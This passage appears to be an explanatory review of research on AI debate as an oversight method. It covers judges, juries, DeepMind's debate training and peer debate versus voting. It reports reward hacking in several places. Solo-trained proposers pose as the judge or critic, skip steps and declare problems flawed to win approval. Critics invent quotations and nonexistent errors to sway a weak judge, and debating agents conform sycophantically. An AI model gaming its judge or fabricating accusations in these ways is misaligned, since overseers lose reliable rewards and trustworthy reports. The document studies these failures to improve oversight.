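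They scored the judges by macro-F1. An F1 score combines how often a judge's "correct" verdicts are right with how many of the correct solutions it recognises. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "incorrect" verdicts, so a judge that approves everything can't get above 50%. Elasky and colleagues also read samples of transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own checking:

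| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
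| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the first three pairings. Both failed in the other two, where the critic was not measurably better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic to read.

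In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that gap can't explain why only some pairings succeeded. But five pairings are few, and because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models.

In the three successful pairings, debate helped mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved, which fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The share of right solutions that the judge rejected hardly changed. This matters for training because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the result on code, where adding a second consultant still did worse than debate. Elasky and colleagues did not run that comparison on the logic puzzles.

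The replies and counter-replies that give debate its theoretical power rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic was also free to agree, and both sides could win or lose together. The study is therefore better evidence for getting a second opinion than for debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it. The later rounds might still matter in training, which the experiment did not test.

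### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair in three turns of at most 100 words. The 507 participants, recruited online, each took part in one of five conditions. About half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

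When people judged a pair of statements before and after reading a debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were correct before the debate and 53 after it. A change this large would be unlikely if debate made no difference (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

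The comparison is less clear than these figures suggest. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and the consultancy group slightly above it, so the debate group had more room to improve. The debate group's final score isn't clearly better than guessing for a group of 92. The two groups' final scores were about nine points apart, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The consultant also had to defend the false statement in half the sessions, which made this version of consultancy a weak baseline.

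Carro and colleagues also asked another group about a different pair of statements on the same topic as the debate. These people scored 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. They may have learned something about the topic, but this result wasn't clearly better than chance either. More confident people were right more often. Among people who had read a debate and then judged the same statements, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could discard the less confident verdicts, but would then have fewer to train on.

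### Models as judges

For AI judges, Carro and colleagues used the same 100 pairs and presented each debate in both orders. Without any instruction about what to believe, the judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
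| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only the first and last changes are clear. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, and consultancy lowered its accuracy by a similar amount, from 84.38% to 76.56%. The title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgments is too sweeping, because GPT-5.2 improved and most of the others had little to correct.

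Carro and colleagues think most of the models already knew the facts from their training data. A judge that is right 90% of the time gains little from hearing both sides, and the side defending the false statement may talk it out of a correct answer. Khan and colleagues' judges could not have known the answers beforehand, which may be why debate helped them more. Gemma-3-4B probably failed for another reason. It is a very small model and may have been unable to evaluate a much stronger model's arguments.

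Carro and colleagues also tried to put AI judges in the position of the misinformed participants by telling them to hold a particular belief about the topic, which was true for half of them and false for the other half. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made little difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave good reasons, so some of the variation may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions rather than how well it follows an argument.

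### Would a jury be harder to fool?

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time, and with seven judges this rises to 71%. If they all make the same mistakes, adding judges doesn't improve accuracy. If a skilful liar lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, a majority vote of three independent judges is right only 35.2% of the time.

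Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of their human participants and counted votes. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. These were the best results in the study, although they came from regrouping answers already collected. Discussing the debate in groups did not help, as 63% of people were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

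Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, and the dissenting judge tended to give in to the majority. When they didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (25.8% to 17.7%). Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variety of models was responsible. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference in any arrangement.

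These results don't yet show that a jury would stop debaters from exploiting their judges. The debaters in the study defended statements that the researchers had written in advance, and no debater learned from the verdicts. A debater that learned from them could search for false claims that most of the jury finds plausible, and a varied jury would help only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

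## Training debaters against each other: Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models, but most tests have used debaters that learned nothing from the verdicts. A model that does learn from the verdicts may learn to exploit the judge. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent can prevent this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with and without a critic. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one language model grades another's outputs and the grades serve as the reward. With a critic, the model's answers became slightly better and stayed good for much longer. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, and debate worked only after the team limited how much the critic could write.

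### An earlier attempt with assigned sides

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had already trained debaters in a more artificial setting. Two copies of Llama3-8B debated multiple-choice questions about a short story, with one defending the right answer and the other defending the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. Training then raised the likelihood of higher-reward speeches relative to lower-reward speeches for the same side.

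Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a consultant produced no such improvement. However, the debaters' replies to each other may have contributed little. When the judge read speeches from two consultants side by side, one for each answer, most of the difference between consultancy and debate disappeared.

When debaters are assigned sides, researchers also can't tell whether debate improves the answers a model gives on its own, which is what a developer most wants to know. A debater that has to defend a wrong answer can't switch to the right one.

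### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its answer. In their solo baseline, a proposer reads a mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes a solution ending in a final answer. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether that answer is right. The judge is frozen, meaning it is not trained during the experiment. On its own, it solves 66.7% of the held-out problems. The proposer, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, starts slightly below this level and soon overtakes it. The team chose this pairing to imitate a future in which developers use one generation of models to grade the next.

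For debate, the researchers added a critic that reads the solution and argues against it. The judge then reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always sum to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Averaging eight votes makes the reward less noisy than a single verdict. In a longer version, the proposer also writes a rebuttal, which receives the same r as its solution.

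One network plays both roles under different instructions, as in SPIRAL. For each problem, the training system picks one turn at random, samples several alternatives for it and plays each through to a verdict. For example, if it picks the critique, the model writes several critiques of the same solution and is rewarded for those that persuade the judge. The model is updated only on the chosen turn, so in the two-turn version about half the training is on solutions and half on critiques.

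The team knew the right answers but kept them from the judge. They used these answers to measure accuracy and to train a comparison model, which received a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The comparison model's accuracy is a rough upper limit for what a proposer could learn from an AI judge.

### Measuring how far the judge is fooled

A judge's accuracy can look respectable even when its verdicts are worthless. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

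MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge approves and rejects. TN and FP are the numbers of wrong answers that it rejects and approves. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Here are three imaginary judges of 100 solutions, of which 70 are right:

| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy | MCC |
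|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 65 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 90% | 0.76 |
| Too lenient | 70 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 75% | 0.35 |
| Too harsh | 30 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 60% | 0.43 |

The MCC falls when the judge is too lenient, which benefits the proposer, or too harsh, which benefits the critic. The team treats a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

### A small gain at the peak and a larger one afterwards

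The highest accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for solo training, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Debate therefore closed

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

of the gap between solo training and training on true answers.

The 45% is uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences. The share would be 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval (73.7%), and 66% if the peak with true answers were at the lower end of its interval (75.9%). The figures come from three solo runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the solo peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

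The more important difference came after the peak, when the reward in the solo runs kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily and the proposer's accuracy declined. Under debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

A developer who needs an AI judge usually doesn't have the true answers, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The 72.6% figure comes from stopping solo training at the best possible moment, which the team could identify only because they had the answers. In practice, a developer would probably train for too long and end up with lower accuracy. Debate is much less sensitive to when training stops.

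The proposer changed more slowly in the debate run, which complicates the comparison. To keep debate stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The proposer therefore had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses. A solo run at the same low learning rate might also have declined later. But slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak or why the two proposers ended up behaving so differently.

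### What the solo proposer learned

In the solo runs, the proposer added comments to its solutions, posing as the judge or an opposing critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated the proposer's steps instead of checking them. Under debate, the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks.

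Tricks like these carry over easily to new problems because they work on almost any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from true answers did much worse on held-out problems than on those it had trained on. The solo model's ability to win over the judge carried over much better. A fairly small number of training problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour everywhere.

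The team also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, which led to faster reward hacking. In the second, the proposer had to write short numbered steps, and accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply.

### A weaker judge and the value of a rebuttal

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this judge, the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy were both highest with a critique and a rebuttal, lower with a critique alone, and lowest with no critic. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped, because the critique already kept the judge reliable.

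With the rebuttal, training with the weak judge produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the stronger judge and a critique alone. The weak judge's MCC was lower throughout but fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how quickly a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start.

This is encouraging for the theory of debate, which depends on replies and counter-replies. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that later rounds rarely changed the verdict when the debaters were untrained. Training may make rebuttals necessary by producing a critic that makes false accusations.

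With the weak judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid criticisms were almost always about copying mistakes. The proposer used its rebuttals to accuse the critic in bold type and capitals. Even so, when there was a rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and the proposer's original solutions were better.

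### When rewards and instructions conflict

In another test, the team instructed the proposer to give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as under normal instructions.

This happened in solo training as well as in debate, so the test is better evidence about reinforcement learning than about the effect of having an opponent. Debate kept its other advantages, a higher peak and a more reliable judge. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild, because a bad instruction is easier to override than a bad habit a model has already learned.

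Rewards can override good instructions too. In most debates, the team told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions and raised only serious errors. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to make the strongest case against every solution.

When the team used the weak judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic kept reporting arithmetic errors that did not exist throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

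### Checking for cycles

A steady win rate between training partners can't show whether they are improving, standing still or cycling. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched saved proposers and critics from points in training up to 5% of the run apart. If either side is improving, its later versions should do better against the same opponent.

The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through the run and the critic until about 25%. After that the results were fairly stable, and the team saw no clear cycles. This is better evidence against cycling than the nearly even win rates reported for SPIRAL, but comparing versions from nearby points in training could miss a slow cycle. AlphaStar's developers found much of the forgetting in naive self-play by testing agents against all their past versions.

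Following the KataGo example, a team could also test debate by freezing the trained critic and judge and training a new proposer to fool them. If accuracy fell while the reward rose, it would show that the original training had produced a pair of players that merely happened not to exploit each other.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The stable results depend on word limits. In preliminary runs without them, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic can win against every solution, right and wrong answers get the same reward, so the proposer has nothing to learn from.

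The team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. All three kept training stable. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type heavily and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy did not fall. Kenton and colleagues conclude that hacking the judge is "probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players.

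I think this is as important as the main result. The word limits address one known bias of one judge, and another judge might have biases that debaters can exploit within 100 words. The limits may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error in a long proof, even though it can reason privately at any length.

Part of the trouble is that the critic moves second, so it can adapt its critique to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any critique. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some merit in this, because it forces the proposer to be thoroughly convincing. They are also not very worried about a critic that lies. Only the proposer's first answer matters after training, so the critic can act like a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. They are less happy with the critic's style in practice, which included capital letters and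 talk of catastrophic flaws.

One weakness of the lawyer analogy is that the proposer and the critic are the same network, so the deployed model has also been rewarded for making false accusations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope that debate will prevent misalignment that develops when training rewards bad behaviour, but in this experiment debate itself rewarded some bad behaviour. The model may be dishonest only when it acts as the critic, but the experiment measured only whether final answers were right. Using separate networks would avoid the problem but require twice the memory.

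The critic seems able to learn to recognise errors, even though it argues poorly. In a separate experiment, the team froze the proposer and used the true answers to reward the critic for classifying solutions correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether for or against the solution, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy. This second critic is close to a cooperative helper, but training it requires the true answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

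### A rival result: more accuracy and more exploitation

Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time and highlighted the opposite problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer in that experiment became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious critiques.

The experiments differ in how much the models had left to learn. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which could already solve and check most of the problems in their dataset. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic that is already good at finding mathematical errors can gain little by getting better at it, so most of its further progress may come from rhetoric. Google DeepMind's harder problems gave both players more mathematics to learn.

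Word limits are the other likely reason the two teams reached different conclusions. Google DeepMind's own critic dominated the game when there were no word limits, so the teams disagree less about critics than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a critic will exploit a weak judge if it can, and Google DeepMind found a way to contain this in one setting.

A proposer can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose a critic's objections lead the judge to reject 90% of right answers and 99% of wrong ones. If 70 out of 100 answers are right, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is only 0.16. But a right answer is still ten times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so training still favours solving the problem. Training suffers most when the judge's errors favour particular kinds of wrong answer, because the proposer can then learn to produce them. A falling MCC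 is therefore a warning, but it doesn't measure how much the errors will harm training.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Kenton and colleagues say that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. In preliminary runs, training with a frozen critic did no better than solo training and sometimes did worse, as did debates that allowed draws. A case for competition needs the comparison with a frozen critic, but the team gives few details of it.

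Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in a longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then selected the outputs that the judge rewarded most, to imitate training without changing any model's weights.

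In best-of-n selection, a player draws n outputs at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one that scores highest. If the worst of N outputs has rank 1 and the best has rank N, the chance of keeping the output of rank k is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 outputs and n = 10, the best one is selected 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random draw. The critic first selects the critiques that most reduce the judge's confidence in each solution. The proposer then selects the solutions that hold up best against them. The researchers can vary n for each player separately, which lets them compare an ordinary critic with an optimised one.

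On ten programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered the solutions' accuracy, as in Google DeepMind's solo runs. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect, and optimising the critic or the rebuttals then made almost no difference. Having a rebuttal at all improved accuracy on the programming problems and on ARC-AGI-1 logic puzzles, but reduced it on formal proofs. On the programming problems and logic puzzles, debate also did better than giving the proposer more tokens for thinking.

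The evidence against optimising the critic is not strong. The main experiments used only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that sampling noise could hide a small benefit. The debaters also could not reason privately, so critics often raised several supposed flaws before they found a real one, by which point the judge may have stopped believing them.

One of the published examples shows that selection can reward a critique that reaches the right verdict through a false calculation. A random walker starts at the centre of a small network with two arms, each one step long, and a program has to calculate how many steps it will take on average to visit both ends. The right answer is 5. The walker needs one step to reach an end and one to return, and then three more on average, because it chooses the unvisited end only half the time and each wrong choice adds two steps. The program's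 formula gives 6. A weak critique also arrived at 6 and found no error in this case. A strong critique correctly declared the formula wrong, but did so by claiming that the answer was 4. The judge accepted this calculation and gave the program no chance of being correct.

A follow-up comment on the study suggests that extra critiques help mainly by reducing noise. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy substantially. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming problems when there was also a rebuttal. If this holds more widely, a developer might get much of the benefit of debate by using a few independent critics without training them.

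The two teams' results may still be compatible, because best-of-n selection is much weaker than reinforcement learning. It can only pick from what an untrained model already writes, and it starts afresh on each question. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick much more common, as it did when Google DeepMind's solo proposer began posing as the judge in almost every solution. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that optimising the critic might help once the proposer begins exploiting the ordinary one.

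*RLAC* (2025) gives some evidence for training the critic. Its critic picks out a specific flaw that a program or other external validator can check, and it trains on the result. In a coding test, the generator solved 93.3% of problems on the first attempt with a learning critic and 92.1% with a static one, a small gain. The critic can't win with a false claim because the validator checks it. This check would have stopped Google DeepMind's critic from inventing errors, but it works only when something other than a persuadable judge can check the claims.

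### Slower training, on mathematics only

Debate took more training steps than the solo method to reach its peak, and it also required the model to generate critiques and the judge to read them. Kenton and colleagues add that the two roles may interfere with each other when they share a network. Their comparison therefore shows that debate can produce a better model, but not that it is the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

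All of Google DeepMind's experiments used mathematics problems with a single checkable answer, which made reward hacking easy to measure but made part of the judge's work harder. The judge had to rule on the final answer, not the argument, and a solution that contains a mistake can still reach the right answer. Finding a mistake was therefore not enough to settle the debate, and the judge might have to solve the problem itself.

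The method is meant for tasks without a reliable answer key, such as open-ended research or writing code that is easy to maintain, where a persuasive but false argument may be harder to detect. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to try the method on such tasks and suggest measuring progress with a stronger AI judge that isn't used in training. That would help, provided the stronger judge doesn't miss the same errors as the weaker one.

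More elaborate forms of debate have even less support from training experiments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. I'm not convinced, because they used a model with one billion parameters and updated the prover at most 20 times. Before any training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the model may have been too weak to play the game.

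## Debate among peers compared with voting and self-correction

In the method researchers usually call multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer. There is no judge, and the agents share a goal instead of taking opposing sides. None of them earns a reward for finding a flaw in another's reasoning. This makes the method a useful comparison for debate before a judge, because if agents improve just by exchanging arguments, opposition may not be what makes debate work.

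### Answer, read, revise

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the best-known version of peer debate in 2023 to make language models more accurate. Each agent first answers the question alone. It then receives the question again, along with its own answer and the other agents' answers, and revises its response. After a fixed number of rounds, the agents vote.

Debate could plausibly improve answers, because an agent that made a mistake may notice it when it reads a correct solution. But a group can also vote without debating, so a fair test has to compare debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. Debate also takes more computation, because five agents that answer once and revise twice write 15 answers instead of five and have to read each other's as well.

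### What the vote contributes

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison on seven tests, which cover arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgments about which of two texts is more helpful or harmless. The groups had five copies of the same model. These are the average scores when every agent reads all the others:

| Method | Answers written per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
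|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 20 | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting did better than debate while using a third as many answers or fewer. Most of its lead came from the two mathematical tests. On arithmetic, for example, Qwen scored 99% with voting and 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other five tests, debate was on average 1.3 points ahead of voting with Qwen and 1.4 points behind with Llama. Voting and debate were also nearly level in a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents. Overall, debate did not improve scores enough to justify the extra answers it needed.

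Earlier studies reported that debate beat voting, but Choi and colleagues think this may be partly due to how those studies extracted the answers. They scored the same school mathematics test in two ways. With the extraction method from Du's work, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told each agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Debate may have looked better than voting partly because agents that had read other answers wrote their own in a form the grading program could recognise.

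### Why talk may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's belief as weights on the possible answers, like an urn of coloured balls. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random. When it reads the group's answers, it adds one ball for each.

Suppose five identical agents each have an urn with ten balls, six of which stand for the right answer. On average, three of the five answers will be right. After adding one ball for each answer, each agent has an expected 9 right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. If all five answer correctly, the share rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%. If only one does, it falls to 7 out of 15, or 47%. These gains and losses cancel on average.

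In general, if an urn holds S balls, a share p of them right, and the agent reads n answers that are each right with probability p, the expected new share is

(S · p + n · p) / (S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Further rounds may make an agent more confident, but under these assumptions they don't make it more likely to be right.

Voting helps, as it can with a jury of independent judges. With two possible answers, the majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time. With more than two possible answers and enough agents, voting works even if each agent is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is the most likely one.

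The theorem concerns individual agents, but the urn model also suggests why a vote after debate might be less useful. In the example, one exchange lowers the majority's accuracy from 68.3% to 67.5%, although each agent is still right 60% of the time. All five have added the same balls, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

### Does the argument hold for real agents?

The most questionable assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Supporters of debate expect a good argument to be more persuasive than a bad one. If agents in the example added two balls for each right answer and one for each wrong answer, their expected accuracy would rise from 60% to about 66% in a single round. The theorem therefore shows that talk needs some bias towards the truth to help.

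Choi and colleagues found little sign of such a bias. From the first exchange to the fifth, the average agent's accuracy was roughly flat on most tests, as the theorem predicts, although with Qwen it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The largest change seems to have come earlier. A Qwen agent answering arithmetic questions alone was right 81% of the time, but after the first exchange the average agent was right only 54% of the time. Reading other answers did harm, either by misleading the agents or by leading them to write answers that were harder to extract.

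The theorem also requires each agent's chance of being right to match the average among the agents it reads. This condition holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when they read only some of the others or when the agents differ. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and another 40%, and each has ten balls. After they read both answers, the better agent's expected chance of being right falls to 76.7% and the weaker agent's rises to 43.3%, but their average stays at 60%. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for the combined beliefs of any mixed group in which everyone reads everyone and all the urns are the same size.

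If the urns differ in size, the average can move. When the better agent has 40 balls instead of 10, it is harder to sway, and the average rises to 61.2%. When the weaker agent has the larger urn instead, the average falls to 58.8%. A mixed group can therefore benefit from talking if the agents that know more are also harder to sway.

To test mixed groups, Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different personas, such as doctor, programmer and mathematician. Debate scored 84.2% on the medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting, a difference of five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, voting scored 93.7% and debate 80.3%. Personas are a weak test of diversity, since a model told to be a doctor has the same knowledge as a copy told to be a programmer, and probably makes many of the same mistakes.

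### When agents revise alone

Agents in a group can also revise their answers without talking to each other. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with self-correction in teams of ten identical agents. In both conditions, the agents answered, revised twice and voted, but under self-correction each agent saw only its own previous answer. In another control condition, agents read reasoning from unrelated problems.

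The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. MMLU-Hard has 100 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting, and GSM-Hard has 1,017 school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Method | MMLU-Hard | Tokens per question | GSM-Hard | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, brief answer | 57.3% | 253 | 25.6% | 207 |
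| One agent, told to work carefully and check | 66.7% | 619 | 43.5% | 630 |
| Ten agents, self-correction | 66.7% | 6,170 | 61.0% | 5,396 |
| Ten agents, unrelated reasoning | 65.0% | 14,067 | 63.2% | 13,410 |
| Ten agents, debate | 60.7% | 17,401 | 58.8% | 18,240 |

On MMLU-Hard, a single careful agent did as well as the self-correcting team and better than the debaters, using less than 4% of the tokens that debate used. On GSM-Hard, teams did far better than one agent, but they did not need to communicate to do so. Agents even benefited more from irrelevant reasoning than from each other's solutions.

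Debate used more tokens than self-correction mainly because the debaters read more. On MMLU-Hard, they read 15,089 tokens per question, compared with 3,391 under self-correction, but wrote slightly fewer. Developers usually pay less for tokens a model reads than for those it writes, so the difference in price would be smaller than the difference in tokens.

The six-point gap on MMLU-Hard is uncertain because much of it comes from one bad debate run. Debate scored 63%, 65% and 54% in three runs on the same questions, while self-correction scored 68%, 64% and 68%. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made the agents' answers more random, debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%, which was not a significant difference. The gap on GSM-Hard is only about two points, but it was measured on ten times as many questions. Across all the models and settings, debate never did significantly better than self-correction.

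### How talking weakens the vote

In the last round on MMLU-Hard, debaters abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Since they were right about 60% of the time, the losses and gains nearly cancel out. Debaters would also have abandoned some of the right answers without any discussion. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents abandoned 6.9% of right answers under debate and 6.2% when they revised alone.

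The vote accounts for more of the difference. On MMLU-Hard, the average agent was right 59.9% of the time after debate and 62.2% after self-correction, in which agents worked separately. Voting raised accuracy by only 0.8 points after debate, to 60.7%, but by 4.5 points after self-correction, to 66.7%. This is the same effect as in the urn example, where a vote becomes less useful once the agents share their mistakes.

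Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the problem to conformity. They report that Qwen adopted the most common answer among the other agents 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard, and call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others at the expense of the truth. The figure probably overstates conformity, because it seems to include agents that already held the popular answer. Before the agents had read anything, on average 87% of each team already gave the same answer. When agents read answers to unrelated questions, the apparent adoption rate was 25%, about what chance would produce with four options.

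The evidence of conformity is better on GSM-Hard, where the share of agents giving the most common answer started at 58% and rose to 73% under self-correction and 84% under debate. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the share reached 96.5% under debate, but debate scored 4.4 points below self-correction. In the juries of AI judges described earlier, dissenting judges also tended to give in.

Ministral-3-8B was much easier to mislead. In the last round on GSM-Hard, its agents abandoned 70% of their right answers, and the team scored 20.7% under debate and 48.3% under self-correction. Self-correction succeeded where debate failed in 100 cases. In 56 of those cases, most of the team had the right answer before the debate began.

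### Longer debates and proposed repairs

If talking makes agents more alike, longer discussions may make their answers less accurate. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, varied the length of discussions among three Llama 3 8B agents on StrategyQA, a test that requires several steps of reasoning. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as the rounds before the vote increased from one to ten, although it jumped at the tenth. Adding agents tended to raise accuracy slightly. Both trends are weak, but the first matches Choi and colleagues' averages, which also fell as debates grew longer.

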